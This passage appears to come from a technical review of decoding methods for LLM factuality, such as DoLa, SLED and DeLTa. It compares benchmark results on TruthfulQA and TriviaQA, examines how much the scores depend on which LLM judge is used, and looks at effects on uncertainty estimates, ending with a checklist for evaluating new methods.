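A chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason before answering, raised the TruthfulQA score by 12 points and Llama 3 8B's TriviaQA accuracy from 75.6% to 81.2% on 500 questions. The TriviaQA gain is better evidence of improved recall, because most of those questions don't involve a misconception. Yu and colleagues tested four decoding methods on Llama 3.1 8B, and none raised the TriviaQA score by more than half a point. The advantage of reasoning also fits the finding by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues that reasoning recovers many facts a model has encoded but can't recall directly.

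The prompt's benefit seems to depend on the model. On TriviaQA, the prompt raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by about 16 points from 62.8%, but raised Llama 3.3 70B's by only 2 points from 90%. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 scored 75.5% with the prompt and 76.1% without it.

Longer answers don't explain the gain on TruthfulQA. A concise version of the prompt scored 75% with answers averaging 245 characters, compared with 61% and 554 characters for greedy decoding. Shorter answers might explain part of the gain, however. Greedy answers on the full benchmark were limited to 128 tokens, and 595 of the 817 stopped mid-sentence. A short answer can finish within the limit and has less room for a false claim. Prompting for a brief answer without reasoning would test this explanation.

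The order of the steps also mattered. When the model answered first and explained afterwards, it scored 59.5%, slightly below greedy decoding. When it wrote an answer and then rewrote it, it scored 73.5% whether or not it criticised the first answer in between, so the critique itself may contribute little.

Some of the prompting results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Telling the model to act as a fact-checker gave 93% on the first 100 questions and 80.2% on all 817. This prompt also tells the model to consider common beliefs, which is a strong hint about what TruthfulQA tests. The standard prompt scored 69% in this comparison, but greedy decoding scored 59% on the same 100 questions in the main comparison. Repeated greedy runs varied by only one to three points, so something else in the setup must have changed.

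Prompting has a practical advantage over DoLa and SLED because it doesn't need access to hidden states. Sun estimates that it uses about 1.5 times as much compute as greedy decoding, or half as much for the concise version.

### The same answers under different judges

In the self-critique test, the model wrote an answer and then revised it. Sun saved both versions for all 817 questions and had three models judge them, so any difference between the rows below comes from the judge:

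| Judge | First answers | Revised answers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |
| Qwen 235B | 50.9 | 53.6 | +2.7 | +0.1 to +5.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 | 35.5 | −3.9 | −6.5 to −1.5 |

Changing the judge moved the baseline by almost 22 points, more than the gains reported for most decoding methods. This alone wouldn't matter if every judge were equally strict with both sets of answers, but the effect of self-critique also changed direction, from a statistically significant gain under Llama to a statistically significant loss under Astra.

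The disagreement comes mostly from long revisions. The model could use up to 256 tokens for a revision, twice the limit for the first answer. For the 408 revisions longer than the first answer, the difference was +7.1 points with Llama as the judge, +4.2 with Qwen and −7.4 with Astra. For the 382 shorter ones, there was no clear difference with any judge.

A strict judge may penalise longer answers because a single false claim makes the whole answer untruthful. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false. An answer with four claims is then entirely true 81% of the time, and one with eight claims 66% of the time. A more lenient judge may overlook a minor error and reward the longer answer for being complete.

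Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so it isn't clear which judge is right. The newer judges don't agree with each other against Llama either. Qwen's and Astra's truthfulness verdicts matched on only 74% of the greedy and TRACE-LD answers.

Running the same judge twice can reverse a small difference between methods. When Llama 3.3 70B judged the greedy and TRACE-LD answers a second time, it repeated its verdict on 94.5% of them, but TRACE-LD went from 2.0 points below greedy decoding to 1.0 above it. Scores also vary with the wording of the judge's instructions. Under three versions, one set of 100 greedy answers scored 76%, 80% and 83%.

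The choice of judge affects the evidence on decoding methods because these methods often change the length and style of answers. In Sun's study, only the Llama judge scored DoLa, contrastive decoding and ITI, so their small deficits might also reverse under another judge. TRACE-LD is the exception, since it showed no significant gain in any of four rounds of judging. The chain-of-thought results also rest on one judge, because the answers were lost.

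### Why SLED's reported gains look different

Zhang and colleagues, who developed SLED, report clear gains on instruction-tuned models. With SLED, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 38.7% to 55.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and MC1 rose from 38.9% to 42.2% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Sun didn't test SLED, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Several differences between the studies could explain why their results point in opposite directions.

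SLED's 3.3-point gain for Llama 3 8B is on multiple-choice questions, whereas Sun used free-form answers. The gain may also come partly from SLED's large penalty for tokens outside the top k.

The free-form gain for Llama 2 is more convincing. Refusals fell from 17.5% to 11.0%, but the other answers also improved. Assuming the judge counted every refusal as truthful, the truthful share of attempted answers rose from 51% to 63%, whereas DoLa raised it only to 52%.

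That gain was measured on an older model and scored only by the fine-tuned GPT-3 judge. In their re-run, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found no such gain on newer models. They reproduced the Llama 2 scores only for StrategyQA and GSM8K, so the re-run doesn't confirm the TruthfulQA gain.

Hyperparameter tuning may account for some of the difference. SLED's developers used about 5% of the data to choose its settings, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues chose them on GSM8K. A strong correction can ruin a long calculation, so settings that suit mathematics may be too weak for short answers about misconceptions.

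The simplest explanation is that SLED helped Llama 2 chat under the conditions SLED's developers used, but does little for newer models. Testing this would require running both generations of models with the same prompt, tuning SLED separately for each benchmark, and giving the saved answers to several judges.

### DoLa's scores for the same model in different papers

Later papers often use DoLa as a baseline, so readers can compare their results for the same model. The table shows scores for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, taken from the SLED paper and from *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, which introduced END. Each cell gives the score for greedy decoding first and for DoLa second.

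| Measure | SLED paper | END paper |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 59.2 → 58.0 | 58.4 → 61.9 |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 79.0 → 87.0 | 80.5 → 86.5 |
| TruthfulQA, both | 38.7 → 45.8 | 39.4 → 49.0 |
| TruthfulQA, refusals | 17.5 → 13.1 | 20.3 → 14.0 |
| MC1 | 35.6 → 33.4 | 33.5 → 33.7 |
| MC2 | 57.5 → 61.9 | 50.6 → 50.5 |
| MC3 | 32.1 → 30.4 | 24.4 → 24.6 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 56.8 → 56.7 | 57.0 → 56.6 |

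The papers report that DoLa makes this model's answers more informative and has almost no effect on FACTOR's Wikipedia set, but their results differ on whether it makes the answers more truthful. The multiple-choice scores differ even more, with baseline MC2 scores almost 7 points apart. Different scoring rules probably explain this, since Zhang and colleagues left out the final softmax for greedy decoding as well as for SLED. In their results, DoLa raised MC2 but lowered MC1 and MC3, so the MC2 gain probably comes from a change in the spread of the scores.

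Yu and colleagues found a larger shift towards informative answers in newer models. With DoLa, the share of informative answers from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B rose by 24 points, but the share of truthful answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1%. Multiplying the informative and truthful shares gives an apparent gain of 15 points. The 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern, with the share of truthful answers falling by 13 and 16 points.

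Sun may have found no gain from DoLa because DoLa mostly makes a model say more, which helps less when the model's answers are already informative. In Sun's main comparison, 69% of the greedy answers were informative, compared with 42% in Yu and colleagues' test.

DoLa scored 17 points below greedy decoding on FACTOR's 236 expert-written questions, both for Llama 2 7B chat in the END paper and for the base model in *LayerCake*. Even with so few questions, the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

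Results in different papers aren't always independent, either. The END paper took its multiple-choice scores from earlier work. All six StrategyQA scores in *LayerCake* for greedy decoding, DoLa and SLED on Llama 2 7B and 13B match those in the SLED paper to two decimal places. They are probably copies, so their agreement adds no evidence.

*DeLTa* includes a control that most papers lack. It tests the plausibility constraint by itself, without any contrast between layers. The models are base models, but the result matters for any comparison with DoLa. Each cell shows ordinary decoding, the constraint alone, the better of two DoLa settings, and DeLTa:

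| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.1 / 44.1 / 41.9 / 44.1 | 11.5 / 13.0 / 12.8 / 13.0 | 78.7 / 81.6 / 76.3 / 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.3 / 54.5 / 53.3 / 54.1 | 16.0 / 18.2 / 17.2 / 17.9 | 31.0 / 35.8 / 33.7 / 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 / 53.8 / 53.2 / 53.8 | 14.0 / 16.4 / 15.6 / 16.4 | 42.8 / 47.8 / 46.1 / 50.1 |

The constraint alone beat DoLa in all nine cases. It also matched or beat DeLTa on both recall tests, although the paper concludes that DeLTa extracts knowledge beyond what filtering provides. But DeLTa added 2.3 to 2.4 points on GSM8K for two of the models.

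The ordinary baseline presumably used sampling, because removing improbable tokens can't change which token greedy decoding picks. If so, most of these gains over the baseline come from sampling fewer unlikely tokens. The constraint was less useful on free-form TruthfulQA, where it lowered the combined score for Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

### Effects on uncertainty estimates

A decoding method can also make it harder to tell when a model is unsure. Many systems use the model's probabilities to decide which answers to reject or send to a person. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested how decoding methods affect estimates of the model's uncertainty in question answering, summarisation, translation and programming.

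They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well uncertainty identifies poor answers. It rejects the most uncertain answers first and tracks the average quality of the rest. A score of 100 means ranking by uncertainty is as good as ranking by true quality, and a negative score means the more confident answers tend to be worse. The table gives results for TriviaQA, with uncertainty based on the probability of the whole answer. The last column shows the average entropy of the next-token distribution. Both pairs list greedy decoding first and DoLa second.

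| Model | Prediction-rejection ratio | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 63.0 → 61.2 | 0.13 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned on human feedback | 20.8 → 20.1 | 0.80 → 0.41 |
| Zephyr 7B | 64.9 → 63.9 | 0.44 → 0.26 |

DoLa made the models look much more certain but hardly improved their answers. Word overlap with the reference answers rose from 11.4 to 11.6 for Llama 2 and from 5.8 to 5.9 for Llama 3. A cut-off for rejecting uncertain answers that works with greedy decoding would therefore let through too many errors with DoLa. DoLa worsened the ranking of answers only slightly in these models, but more in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, where the ratio fell from 71.4 to 65.0.

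The extra confidence follows from DoLa's formula. In the invented example about Washington State, the final layer gave Olympia a probability of 0.35, and DoLa raised this to 0.89. The plausibility constraint also raises confidence when it leaves only one token, because that token's probability becomes 1. One way to avoid the problem would be to choose tokens with DoLa but measure confidence with the model's ordinary probabilities, which DoLa calculates anyway.

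Contrastive decoding hurt performance much more on this test. For Llama 2 7B chat, with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama as the amateur, the ratio on TriviaQA fell from 63.0 to 16.0. Answer quality also fell by more than half, so TinyLlama was probably a poor choice of amateur.

Hashimoto and colleagues report an even worse ratio for SLED, −12.7, and describe the method as overconfident. But the underlying figures can't be valid, because their uncertainty score is the negative log-probability of an answer, which is never below zero, and SLED's average on TriviaQA is about −1,721. The software probably used SLED's adjusted scores without converting them to probabilities. Hashimoto and colleagues also set λ to 5 for this test, well above the range where SLED worked in other experiments. SLED's effect on uncertainty is therefore still unknown.

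### Checks for a new result

Sun ends with a seven-point checklist that covers overlap between training and test data, judges, simple baselines, answer style and statistical uncertainty. The following list combines those points with controls from other studies:

1. **Separate tuning from testing.** Choose the settings on different questions from those in the test, and report any overlap with training data.
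2. **Treat the baseline equally.** Use the same prompt, token limit, repetition penalty and scoring rule for every method. Run the baselines again instead of copying old scores, or say which ones are copies.
3. **Test the constraint alone.** Apply it to the model's own scores without a contrast, as *DeLTa* does for text and Yin and colleagues do for vision-language models.
4. **Replace the correction.** Substitute random noise of the same size, or a constant that favours "no" or a refusal. If the gain remains, it doesn't come from facts in the correction.
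5. **Report each part of the score.** Give truthful answers, informative answers and refusals separately, along with answer length. On multiple-choice questions, report MC1 and MC3 as well as MC2.
6. **Use several judges.** Save the answers, score them with judges from at least two model families and with at least two sets of instructions, and have people label a sample.
7. **Test enough questions.** If a method changes the verdict on 20% of questions, a test with 817 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 4.4 points. Detecting a gain of 2 points equally reliably takes about 3,900 questions.
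8. **Include ordinary recall.** Add a benchmark such as SimpleQA Verified, whose questions don't depend on misconceptions, and use current instruction-tuned models.
9. **Compare with prompting.** Ask the same model to reason briefly before it answers, and report the cost of both approaches.
10. **Check the model's confidence.** Measure whether its probabilities still separate correct answers from wrong ones.
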